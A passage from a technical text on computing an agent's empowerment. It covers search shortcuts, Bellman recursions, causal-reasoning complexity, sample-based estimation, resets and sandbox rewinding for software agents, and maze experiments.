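This calculation is fully interventional, since it uses the dynamics and sets the actions from outside, and it takes little computation. But a random sample is no use for finding the maximum if the action sequences needed to reach it are rare. In the state next to the trap, only about one sequence in a million keeps the agent out for 20 steps. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate of the agent's control would be zero instead of 1 bit.

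### Searching states instead of sequences

If every action has only one possible outcome, we can skip both the list and the maximization and just count the states the agent can reach. Each state counts once, no matter which action sequences lead to it or how many do.

A search finds them by spreading outward from the starting state. It looks up where each of the five actions leads, adds any new cells to a list, and does the same for each new cell until it has taken $n$ steps. On the open floor this gives:

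| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Lookups in the search | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 25 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 205 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 905 | 7.79 |

The search visits each cell only once because the robot can stay put, so any cell it can reach early is still reachable at the last step. Without that action, the search would need a separate list for each time step, but the number of lookups would still not grow exponentially with $n$. It would be at most $n$ times the number of states times the number of actions.

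The saving depends on different action sequences leading to the same state. Salge and colleagues describe an agent whose sensors record every action it has taken. Each sequence ends in a different sensor reading, so there are $|A|^n$ reachable states, and a search would have to visit them all. The search would be unnecessary, though, because empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever the agent is.

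In a small maze, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps can reach every cell from every other cell, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and can't be used to tell which places are better. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and use it to warn about having too much power or perception as well as too little. Very long horizons would therefore often be pointless even if they required no extra computation.

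The simple search doesn't work when there is noise, because we need the whole distribution of outcomes for each sequence. Merging can still help, since two sequences with identical outcome distributions count as one input. Suppose the robot's wheels slip in the same way everywhere on an open floor. Then the outcome depends only on how many times the robot takes each action, which leaves 126 distinct inputs at five steps and 1,001 at ten. But a single wall can make the order matter again, because it may block the robot from moving forward and then left while still letting it move left and then forward.

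Listing sequences one by one means going through all $|A|^n$ of them, but a cleverer method may not have to. How much computation it saves depends on how often different sequences have the same effect.

### Splitting the calculation over time steps

Long horizons are not expensive for every quantity. In reinforcement learning, an agent may need to plan hundreds of steps ahead, and it does so with a Bellman equation:

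$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward $r$ for the best action plus the value of the state it leads to, with the latter multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one. We can start from a rough guess and repeatedly update every state's value from those of its neighbors until the values stop changing. Each round extends the horizon by one step and takes the same amount of computation, so the total computation grows in proportion to the horizon.

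*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares empowerment with two other drives that do have such an equation. One favors a wide variety of future actions and states, and the other favors preferred states and informative observations. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. It loses energy at every step and can tell whether a corner has food only by going there, so its state includes its beliefs about both corners.

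The values for the variety-seeking drive settled after about 250 rounds. With five actions, that is 1,250 action evaluations per state, and the discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. For empowerment, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a horizon of five steps and about 50 iterations of Blahut-Arimoto, which takes 156,250 sequence evaluations per state. They left out a horizon of ten because they judged that it would take too much computation. With the same number of iterations, it would take about 488 million evaluations per state.

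The two food sources are eight moves apart, so an agent with a horizon of five can't take the far one into account. The empowerment agent went to one source and stayed near it. Its lack of exploration may be partly due to the short horizon, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote needed to keep the computation feasible, rather than to empowerment itself.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote state that empowerment can't be decomposed recursively the way their other two drives can. On the open floor, moving left and then right brings the robot back to where it started, and so does staying put twice. The value of starting with a left move therefore depends on which end positions the other sequences already reach. But in a Bellman equation, the value of the next state can't depend on what the agent might have done instead.

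Directed information looks more promising, because it is already a sum over time steps. Abel and colleagues extended it to arbitrary windows of two sequences. Each term in their version is the information that the first window so far gives about one element of the second window, given the part of the first sequence before its window and all earlier elements of the second sequence. They prove that we can split either window in two and add up the results for the parts. Each term still depends on the whole history, so this doesn't yet give a recursion that takes little computation. But if the agent sees the full state and picks its action from that alone, the directed information from its actions to the states that follow becomes a sum of one-step terms, $I(A_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t)$, each of which depends only on the current state.

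Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya published a Bellman equation built on such terms in 2019. Without external rewards, and in the notation of *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, it is

$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi,\,q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\left[\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}+\gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\beta$ is a weight, and $q$ is an estimate of which action took the agent from $s$ to $s'$. When the estimate is as accurate as possible, the average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state.

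So one version of empowerment does have a recursion, but it counts the routes the agent can distinguish along the way, whereas five-step empowerment counts only where the agent ends up. On the open floor, each step contributes up to $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits, which makes 11.61 bits over five steps without a discount. This is the logarithm of the 3,125 possible routes. Five-step empowerment is only 5.93 bits because many routes end in the same place. The recursion is fast because it doesn't require computing which routes meet.

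*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* does the same for influence in the opposite direction. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, so an agent that ignores its observations has none. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, which follows from letting the two swap roles. The recursion treats the previous state and action together as a context $c$. If $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the agent takes there, the equation is

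$$V(c)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid c)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid c,s')\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid c,s')}{q(a'\mid c)}+\gamma V(s',a')\Big].$$

In this equation, $q$ is the probability of an action in that context, averaged over the possible next states. The paper proves that repeated updates always converge on a single solution.

The computation again grows exponentially, this time with the number of possible next states. The actions for these states share the same $q$, so we have to choose them together. If $k$ states can follow, there are $|A|^k$ combinations of actions to compare. In one test, wind pushes an agent sideways on a five-lane road. At most three lanes can come next, so its three actions give up to 27 combinations. In a 12-cell room where every move has a random result, an agent with four actions would face about 16.8 million combinations.

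Maximizing empowerment is easier in this respect. With a fixed channel, mutual information is concave in the input distribution, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can converge to the maximum. In the plasticity problem, the environment provides the input and we vary the channel, which is the policy. Mutual information is convex in the policy, so it reaches its maximum at a deterministic policy, and there are $|A|^k$ of those.

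The paper reduces the search by considering the next states one at a time and merging combinations that assign each action the same total probability so far. If all 12 cells in the noisy room are equally likely, only 455 totals remain at the end. If their probabilities are all different, there may be nothing to merge.

This recursion doesn't fully match the definition of plasticity either, a discrepancy the paper acknowledges. In a test with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment, but in the early rounds, policies with equal value under the equation had different amounts of plasticity.

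### Is causal reasoning harder in general?

This extra computation comes from long sequences and from maximization. A separate question is whether reasoning about interventions is harder than reasoning about ordinary probabilities. Complexity theorists have studied this through satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any model makes all the statements in a given list true.

A purely probabilistic statement about the robot might be that its wheels and its next cell agree in 90 per cent of the log. A causal one might be that setting the wheels to the right moves the robot right half of the time. We can also use satisfiability to check whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions, because it does exactly when no model makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false.

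*Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that adding causal statements doesn't move the problem into a harder class. The class depends on how much arithmetic the statements contain. If they only compare probabilities or sums of probabilities, the problem is NP-complete with or without causal statements, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If they include products or conditional probabilities, the problem is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, again in both cases. $\exists\mathbb{R}$ is the class of problems that can be reduced to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

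The proof translates causal statements into probabilistic ones. It uses full descriptions of how the robot's world would respond to every intervention in the statements, such as "the robot goes right if we set the wheels right, and left if we set them left." We can treat each description as an ordinary event with a probability, so a causal statement becomes a statement about the total probability of the descriptions that agree with it.

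There are exponentially many descriptions, which could have made the translation exponentially long. But Mossé and colleagues show that if any model fits the statements, there is also one that fits them in which the number of descriptions with positive probability is no larger than the length of the statements. It is therefore enough to guess a short list of descriptions and an order in which the variables influence each other, then check that the two are compatible.

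Causal questions can become harder than observational ones when the language includes a summation sign, which lets a short statement express a much larger calculation. For example, the sum of a probability over all values of 20 binary variables fits on one line with the sign, but has about a million terms when written out. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) finds that difficulty then increases from observation to intervention to counterfactuals. For observational statements without products, the problem is complete for $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$. A typical question in this class is whether we can set some of the switches in a circuit so that at least half of the settings of the remaining switches turn on a light.

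If the language has products as well as summation, the observational and interventional problems are again equally hard. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023), by van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, proves that both are complete for $\mathsf{succ}\exists\mathbb{R}$, the version of $\exists\mathbb{R}$ for systems of equations that may be exponentially longer than their descriptions. *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* (2024) shows that the observational problem is just as hard without conditional probabilities. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (2024) again translates causal statements into probabilistic ones, which settles an open question about the causal language.

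| What the statements may contain | Observational | Causal | Gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and sums of a few probabilities | NP-complete | NP-complete | No |
| Products or conditional probabilities | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete | No |
| Summation sign, no products | $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete | Harder at higher levels | Yes |
| Summation sign and products | $\mathsf{succ}\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete | $\mathsf{succ}\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete (interventions) | No |

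Knowing which variables influence which can also make a purely observational problem harder. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) shows that, once the causal graph is given, the observational problem with summation but no products is at least as hard as every problem in $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This is because a graph can force two variables to be independent, so the probability that both take particular values is the product of their separate probabilities. Formulas can then express multiplication even though the language has no product operation.

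None of these results shows how hard empowerment is to compute. They concern satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any model fits a set of statements, whereas we have assumed that the model is known. A closer comparison is finding the probability of one causal statement in one known model. Mossé and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that this problem is complete for #P, the class of problems that count solutions. Finding the probability of an ordinary logical statement is also #P-complete. So intervention does not generally make this problem harder either, which agrees with Ay and Zahedi's remark that interventional conditioning is the easier kind once we know the mechanisms.

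Mossé and colleagues distinguish this from the problem of learning causal facts from data. Their results apply after somebody has supplied enough assumptions to reach an answer, and they note that finding reasonable assumptions can itself be hard.

### Estimating mutual information from samples

If we don't know the dynamics, we have to estimate mutual information from data. This takes additional computation, whether the data come from a passive log or a series of experiments.

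A plug-in estimate tends to be too high, because chance patterns in a small sample look like dependence. If the action and the outcome are in fact independent, the estimate from $N$ samples will be too high by roughly

$$\frac{(\text{number of inputs}-1)(\text{number of outcomes}-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

For five actions and five outcomes, about 115 samples reduce this error to a tenth of a bit. For 3,125 action sequences and 61 outcomes, it takes about 1.35 million. The earlier comparison between one pass over a log and a list of sequences therefore made the log method look slightly better than it is, because a single pass can compute five-step mutual information, but the result won't be accurate unless the log is enormous.

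Correcting for this error doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent picks evenly among $K$ action sequences and each sequence has its own outcome, so the mutual information is $\log_2 K$ bits. We can only check whether a sequence always has the same outcome if it occurs more than once. In 1,000 trials, a repeat is more likely than not only if $K$ is below about 720,000, or 19.5 bits. With a trillion sequences, or about 40 bits, we would almost certainly see 1,000 different sequences and 1,000 different outcomes. We would see the same thing if the outcomes were random and unrelated to the actions.

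David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a general form of this limit. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use $N$ samples to guarantee a lower bound on mutual information that grows faster than $\log N$. Each additional bit we want to guarantee therefore multiplies the number of samples we need. Setting the actions ourselves removes common causes but doesn't loosen this limit.

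## Why many trials from the same state are needed

To estimate five-step empowerment by experiment, the robot has to try 3,125 action sequences from the same cell. If its wheels slip, it has to repeat each sequence many times. By the rough rule for keeping the upward bias to a tenth of a bit, that takes about 1.35 million trials, or 432 per sequence. But the robot gets only one try at each moment, so if it moves left, no record can include what would have happened if it had moved right.

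A correlation avoids this problem because every moment in a log counts as another sample, whatever state the robot was in. Pooling moments from different states is riskier when measuring influence because opposite effects cancel out, as they did in the building with reversed controls. This can happen even if the robot picks its actions at random. The trials need to start from the same state, or at least from states where the actions have the same effects.

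If the environment is deterministic, one trial per action sequence is enough. Otherwise, estimates from single trials can be far off. At the sticky door, where going works half the time, the true value is 0.311 bits when the robot chooses evenly between staying and going. If we try each action once, the estimate is 1 bit when the robot gets through, because the two outcomes differ, and 0 bits when it doesn't. Averaging the estimates from many such pairs gives 0.5 bits, which is still too high.

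On an empty floor, the robot could walk back to its starting cell after every trial. At ten seconds per trial, 1.35 million trials would take about five months. But walking back wouldn't restore the starting state after a trial that drained the robot's battery or knocked a cup off a table.

### What makes a world model detachable

The other option is to run the trials on a model of the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces this idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world that let them try out actions mentally before acting. The team adds that a useful world model has to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together. A video generator can produce realistic scenes and still be unreliable for testing actions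 if it fails to track the hidden state.

A world model, in the broad sense, is anything that predicts what the environment does next, given a state and an action. It is detachable if we can set it to a chosen state and run it under any action without acting on the real world. A model can predict very well without being detachable.

We have to be able to set and copy the model's state. The state includes everything that affects later outcomes, so a simulator that tracks the robot's cell but not its battery charge will start some trials from the wrong state.

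We also have to be able to feed in actions that nobody carries out. A program trained to predict the robot's next cell from the belt's direction alone can't do this, because it has no input for the action. A program that takes both the belt's direction and the action lets us try wheels that turn against the belt, but if the log had no such cases, its answer is a guess and can be wrong.

Third, we need to control the model's chance events, such as whether the wheels slip, because some questions require redrawing them in every trial and others require holding them fixed.

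We may also have to restore the agent's memory before each trial. Suppose we want to know how one action affects the rest of a run in which the agent keeps making its own choices. If the agent remembers the previous attempt, it may choose differently this time, and we can't tell whether the action or the memory changed the outcome. We don't need to restore its memory if we fix the whole action sequence in advance and only look at where the robot ends up.

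### Redrawing chance events or holding them fixed

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives a small example in which these two ways of treating chance lead to opposite answers. The agent sets a bit $U$, a fair coin produces a noise bit, and the outcome is $R = U \text{ XOR noise}$, which equals $U$ if the noise is 0 and the opposite of $U$ if the noise is 1.

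| Noise | Outcome if $U=0$ | Outcome if $U=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we hold the noise fixed and run both actions, we compare the two outcomes in one row, which always differ. If we redraw the noise for every trial, we compare the two columns. Each column has a 0 and a 1 that are equally likely, so the outcome has the same distribution whichever bit the agent sets, and the mutual information between the action and the outcome is 0 bits.

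Both answers are correct, but to different questions. Holding the noise fixed gives a counterfactual quantity, which describes what would have happened in this case if the agent had acted differently. Redrawing the noise gives an interventional quantity, such as empowerment, which describes how well the agent can steer the outcome when it doesn't know the noise in advance. If the agent could detect the noise before acting, the noise would be part of the state, and the agent would have 1 bit of control.

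Counting how often paired runs differ can therefore greatly overstate control. If the noise flips the outcome only one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, the same as for the robot with slipping wheels. Yet paired runs with shared noise differ every time, however much noise there is.

We can share noise within pairs and still get the right answer if we draw new noise for every pair and work out the distribution of outcomes for each action separately. It is a mistake to treat the fraction of pairs that differ as a number of bits. Restoring a saved simulation can cause another error, because the saved memory includes the state of the random number generator. A thousand restored runs may all have exactly the same "random" slips, so the generator needs a new seed before each trial.

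### A complete experiment with cellular automata

In a deterministic world, the same starting state always leads to the same outcome, so one pair of runs is enough. LuValle and colleagues prove this for an outcome with two possible values. If a fair coin flip determines whether one bit of the starting state is changed, the mutual information between the coin flip and the outcome is exactly 1 bit when the runs with and without the change end differently, and 0 bits when they end the same.

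They used this result to measure influence in elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on the current values of the cell and its two neighbors. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible neighborhoods, so there are 256 rules.

LuValle and colleagues joined 210 cells into a ring and treated ten neighboring cells as the agent and the other 200 as its environment. The agent's cells followed one rule and the environment's cells followed another. For each pair of rules, the experiment went as follows:

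1. Start from a random pattern and run the ring for 64 steps. Save this state, then continue for 32 steps to get a reference run.
2. Return to the saved state, flip one of the agent's cells, and run the same 32 steps. Count how many environment cells differ from the reference run at each step. Repeat this for all ten of the agent's cells.
3. Do the same for the five environment cells on either side of the agent, and count the differences inside the agent.
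4. Flip each of the agent's cells again, but this time overwrite the environment at every step with its values from the reference run. Count the differences that remain inside the agent during the last 16 steps.

The counts give three scores between 0 and 1. Outward influence, $X$, is the share of environment cells that differ, counting only cells that the flip has had time to reach. Inward influence, $Y$, is the corresponding share for flips in the environment. Retention, $S$, comes from the runs with the overwritten, or clamped, environment. Without clamping, a change could leave the agent and return through the environment, and we would mistake it for one the agent had kept.

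Clamping can raise or lower retention. With rule 30 in the agent and rule 45 in the environment, retention drops from 0.44 to 0.39, so the environment was helping to preserve the change. With rule 45 in the agent and rule 2 in the environment, retention rises from 0.17 to 0.27, so the environment was helping to erase the change.

LuValle and colleagues combine the scores into a coupling score, $C = S(X+Y)$, which can be at most 2. They also define a directional score, $D = S(X-Y)$, which is positive when outward influence is larger. These are some of the results:

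| Agent rule / environment rule | Outward $X$ | Inward $Y$ | Retention $S$ | Coupling $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 18 | 0.260 | 0.362 | 0.416 | 0.259 |
| 30 / 2 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.299 | 0.070 |
| 110 / 60 | 0.026 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.057 |
| 250 / 30 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They tested 2,000 of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs of rules, each from 16 random starting patterns. Coupling was above zero for 1,625 pairs but usually small, with a median of 0.004. Outward influence was larger for 725 pairs, and inward influence was larger for 900.

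An observational measure would have used only the experiment's 32,000 reference runs. The interventions took another 640,000 runs with a free environment and 320,000 with a clamped one. That is 30 extra runs for every reference run, even though the world had no noise and each intervention changed only one cell. Measuring what the agent could do by setting all ten of its cells together would take 1,024 runs from each starting state.

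The scores are causal because the experimenters chose each flip and changed nothing else. But they are averages over many cells and don't add up to a number of bits sent. One flipped bit can carry at most 1 bit of information, even if it changes a hundred cells. The scores can also miss influence that is visible only in combinations of cells. Suppose one cell holds random noise and another holds the same noise XOR the agent's bit. The agent's bit can then be recovered only by reading both cells together.

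The dominant direction of influence also depends on the sizes of the two regions. For a rule 45 agent in a rule 2 environment, inward influence dominates when the agent is six or ten cells wide, and outward influence dominates when it is twenty. Widening the agent also changes which rule some cells follow, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of redrawing the boundary in the same system.

An agent can score high on a causal measure and still use its influence badly. In a separate test, LuValle and colleagues gave a controller a random bit to sense, remember and reproduce, with some noise at every stage. A correct controller succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and one that always did the opposite succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time, although every stage carried exactly the same amount of information in both. They also prove that doing better than chance at this task requires some information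 to pass through every stage. At the correct controller's error rate, the minimum is about 0.25 bits per stage, so a causal score that is too low can rule out good control.

### Repeats without a learned model

A cellular automaton is easy to restore to an earlier state because its whole state is a row of bits. In other environments, there are several ways to get repeated trials without first learning a model of the environment.

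The most direct way to run many trials from the same state is to save and restore it. We copy the complete state, run a trial, put the copy back and run the next one. This works for most simulators and video games.

If an environment can't save its state but can start again, we can return to a state by restarting and replaying every action that led to it. This takes longer as the history grows. Replay is reliable only if the environment is deterministic or we can also repeat its chance events, because otherwise the same actions may lead to a different state.

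If the state is only text, we can keep the text up to some point and have a language model write several continuations. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, note that returning to an earlier state took almost no work in early text-based tasks, because the agent only had to cut off the end of its prompt. To measure the effect of one step in a written solution, we could replace that step, generate many endings for each version, and compare how often they reach the right answer. Each ending uses new random choices, so the noise is redrawn. The method stops working once the agent has done something outside the text, such as removing a file, because deleting the line in which it did so doesn't restore the file.

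Some training methods for language models already rely on repeated trials from the same state. As Dong and colleagues describe, the GRPO algorithm starts a group of runs from one initial state and compares their scores. Tree-GRPO also branches from intermediate states, so runs share their early steps.

We can also look for states that recur in ordinary runs. This needs no resets, but the trials add up slowly. Suppose a robot wanders at random over a floor of 100 cells for 10,000 steps. It visits each cell about 100 times and tries each of its five actions there about 20 times, which is enough for a rough estimate of one-step influence. But 100 visits can cover at most 100 of the 3,125 possible five-action sequences. If the floor also holds a movable box, the robot and box can be in 9,900 combinations of positions, so each combination occurs only about once on average.

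States that look the same may also differ in ways the observer can't see. An agent on a shopping site might return to the same search page in several runs, but with different items in its basket. The basket affects what happens after the agent's next action, and if the agent remembers what is in it, it can affect the action too. The basket is then a common cause of both, and matching runs on the visible page doesn't remove its influence.

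### What resets make possible in theory

Repeated trials from one state are also useful in reinforcement learning, for a separate reason called the double-sampling problem. An agent learning a value function, which predicts future reward, usually checks it against the Bellman equation one observed step at a time. A correct value function satisfies the equation on average, but any single outcome may be better or worse than expected.

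In the sticky door example, suppose that being on the far side is worth 1 and being on the near side is worth 0. The correct value of going is then 0.5. In any single attempt, this prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. A wrong value function that assigns 0.5 to both sides of the door and to the action of going has a squared error of zero every time. A test based on single attempts therefore favors the wrong function, because it penalizes any value function that assigns different values to the possible outcomes.

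Two independent attempts from the same state solve this, because we can multiply their errors instead of squaring one error. For the correct function, each error is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, so the product averages zero, as it should. But an agent that acts once and moves on gets only one attempt.

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an agent can learn if it may return to any state it has already seen. Their SimGolf algorithm runs its current policy for one episode, goes back to every state along the way, and draws many next states for the action it took there. Averaging over these draws removes most of the noise. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, it needs at most about

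$$\frac{H^5\,C_{\mathsf{cov}}^2\,\log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal{Q}|$ is the number of candidate value functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $C_{\mathsf{cov}}$ measures how hard it is for a single distribution of states and actions to cover everything that different policies might visit. The number of states doesn't appear, so the bound can be useful even when there are infinitely many. But halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many samples.

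The bound also holds in environments where a lot happens that the agent can't affect. Mhammedi and colleagues consider states with one part that responds to actions and another that changes on its own, such as a robot's position and the traffic outside. The number of samples needed depends on the size of the part the agent can influence, however complicated the rest is.

SimGolf requires only that the correct value function be among the candidates, whereas earlier methods without resets needed stronger assumptions. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that no method can do as well without resets. SimGolf takes too much computation to be practical. Their second algorithm, RVFS, is efficient but needs stronger assumptions about the environment and the candidates.

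Resets don't help with every learning problem. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) compares several kinds of access to an environment. A local simulator lets the agent return to states it has already seen, as save and restore does. A generative model is more powerful because it gives a sample of the next state for any state and action, including states the agent has never reached.

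An agent may have to find the best policy in a given set without learning a value function. A local simulator, which lets the agent return to any state it has already visited, provably isn't enough to do this with a manageable number of samples, even if the set includes the optimal policy. Starting episodes from a fixed distribution that covers the states well isn't enough either when the set may lack the optimal policy. Having both is enough in environments where a small number of hidden states produce all the observations, provided the starting distribution meets a further condition.

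Both papers are about earning reward, so their bounds don't apply directly to empowerment, but the difference between testing a state and finding it still applies. Resets let us measure what actions do in a state the agent has already reached. To map an agent's empowerment over a whole building, we would also have to get the agent into every room at least once, or have a generative model.

### Rewinding the environment of a software agent

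Many current agents are language models that write code, run programs and change files, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. A sandbox is much harder to rewind than a piece of text. Dong and colleagues stress that its files and running programs must be restored together. Restoring only the files may leave a program holding the contents of a file that no longer exists, while programs restored on their own may be working with files that have since changed.

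Dong and colleagues timed several ways of returning to an earlier state, using a coding agent's recorded attempts to fix bugs in open-source software. The agent explored a tree of possible fixes and returned to an earlier state about 28 times per bug. The table gives the average time for one return and for 3,125 returns in a row, one for each five-step sequence with five possible actions at each step. The second figure is the first multiplied by 3,125 and excludes the time to run the actions.

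| Method | One return | 3,125 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Restart and replay | 14.2 seconds | 12.3 hours |
| Virtual machine snapshot (CubeSandbox) | 0.64 seconds | 34 minutes |
| Virtual machine snapshot (E2B) | 0.42 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Saved changes and a frozen copy of the program (DeltaBox) | 0.0019 seconds | 6 seconds |

Restart and replay was slow because the agent spent 45 per cent of the time starting up again and reloading its indexes, and 51 per cent repeating its earlier actions. Copying the files took only 4 per cent. The two snapshot systems restore an entire virtual machine and spend much of the time waiting for it to respond.

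DeltaBox, a system built by Dong and colleagues, is faster because little changes from one step to the next. On average, a step changed about 12 per cent of the program's memory and 0.005 per cent of the files. DeltaBox therefore stores only the changes to the files and keeps a frozen copy of the program, from which it can quickly start new copies. Returning to an earlier state takes 1.9 milliseconds, or 9.3 if DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to save memory.

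At these speeds, returning to the starting state for each of the 1.35 million trials for noisy five-step empowerment would take about seven months with restart and replay, or 42 minutes with DeltaBox. Both snapshot systems take longer to save a state than to restore it, but that matters less here than in a tree search because we only have to save the starting state once.

*TenonAgent* (2026) describes a way to shut down a sandbox between two actions and rebuild it later from its saved files, without a copy of its running programs. This works only if every action runs as a new process and finishes completely, and nothing that later actions depend on exists only in the sandbox's memory. If an agent starts a background server that it needs later, the system keeps the sandbox running.

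These methods don't restore anything outside the sandbox. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that updates an online database and writes a local report about the changes. Restoring the sandbox removes the report but doesn't undo the database update. Their system intercepts each request to the outside service and records how to undo it. For a database, it saves the old version of every row the agent changes. It can then restore the earlier state by undoing the requests in reverse order. It refuses any request it can't undo. In their tests on system and database administration, this added 1 to 3 per cent to the time the agent took.

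If requests are undone this way, trials can run one after another but not at the same time, because two copies of the agent would be changing the same database. Running trials in parallel requires a service that can create separate branches of its data. The method also assumes that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent uses.

When Guo and colleagues rewind the environment, they deliberately keep the agent's context, which is the text record of what it has done so far. They do this so the agent can learn from failed attempts. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could go back and retry scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. An experimenter measuring influence would have to restore the context as well, because otherwise the agent would begin the second trial remembering the first.

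### How small a stand-in world can be

If we can't copy the real environment, we have to simulate it. A simulation for testing a vacuum cleaner robot can leave out rooms the robot will never enter and details its sensors can't detect. But it must preserve the probability of every sequence of sensor readings for every sequence of actions. No agent with those sensors and actions could distinguish two environments in which these probabilities are all the same.

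A simulation that keeps only the differences a robot can detect can be much smaller than a full one. Suppose a robot can deal the next card from a shuffled deck or gather all the cards and reshuffle, and its camera detects only whether a card is red or black. A full simulation has to store the order of the deck, which has about $8\times10^{67}$ possibilities. The robot can't distinguish between states in which the remaining cards have the same sequence of colors, so we can merge those states, which still leaves about $2\times10^{15}$.

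But the robot doesn't know the order, so it is enough to track how many red and black cards it has dealt since the last shuffle. If it has dealt $r$ red cards and $b$ black ones, the next card is red with probability $(26-r)/(52-r-b)$. Each count runs from 0 to 26, so this model has only 729 states and gives exactly the same probabilities as the full simulation.

In this model, the record of past actions and readings determines the current state. Among models with this property that predict as well as possible, there is always a single smallest one, called the ε-transducer. Merging the states that lead to the same predictions turns any of these models into the ε-transducer. For models with hidden states, the result of merging can depend on which model we start from. Allowing negative "probabilities" can sometimes shrink the description further, but we can't draw random outcomes from the result,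 so we can't use it to run trials.

Replacing the full simulation with a smaller model can also change what it means to repeat a trial. If we make a hundred copies of the full simulation and deal the next card in each, we get the same card every time, because the shuffle has already fixed the order. The 729-state model draws the color afresh each time. To get the same variety from the full simulation, we would have to give each trial a new card order that fits the cards dealt so far.

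The small model is therefore the better tool for computing empowerment given what the robot knows. But we can't use it to answer counterfactual questions, such as which color the robot would have dealt if it hadn't reshuffled. The answer depends on which card was next, which the full simulation specifies and the small model doesn't.

Finding the smallest model doesn't reduce the number of experiments either. To know which states we can merge, we need the probabilities of sensor readings under every action sequence, including those the agent never tried.

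## Experiments where the dynamics are known

Experimenters can easily run thousands of trials from one state in a simulation whose rules they wrote. The program can compute the outcome of any action in any state, including actions the agent never takes. Most early studies of empowerment used such simulations. These studies show how much computation each shortcut saves, and whether the states with high empowerment are the ones we would expect. But they can't show that a method still works when the agent has to learn the dynamics, because their calculations used essentially the same rules as the simulated world.

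### Mazes, boxes and a taxi

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. The agent had the same five actions as the robot on the open floor, and its sensor reported its position. If it walked into a wall, it stayed where it was. The maze is deterministic, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. The table gives the results in bits, with the open floor for comparison.

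| Horizon | Least empowered cell | Most empowered cell | Open floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 | 5.52 | 5.93 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 | 6.41 | 7.79 |

In a dead end, the agent can only stay or back out, which gives 1 bit. With five steps, it can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. At this horizon, a search over states needs at most 205 lookups per starting cell, or 20,500 for the whole map, while listing the action sequences would mean following 312,500 of them.

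Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is surprising, because empowerment uses only the agent's surroundings, while average distance depends on the whole maze. Tom Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv later found a similar relationship in a world with a pushable box and in randomly generated networks. But Salge and colleagues note that nobody has worked out when it holds in general. It fails if the box is too far for the agent to reach within the horizon, because the box then doesn't affect the calculation.

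The box experiments from the same 2005 paper had four versions. The table gives the range of five-step empowerment in bits.

| Sensor reports | Immovable box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
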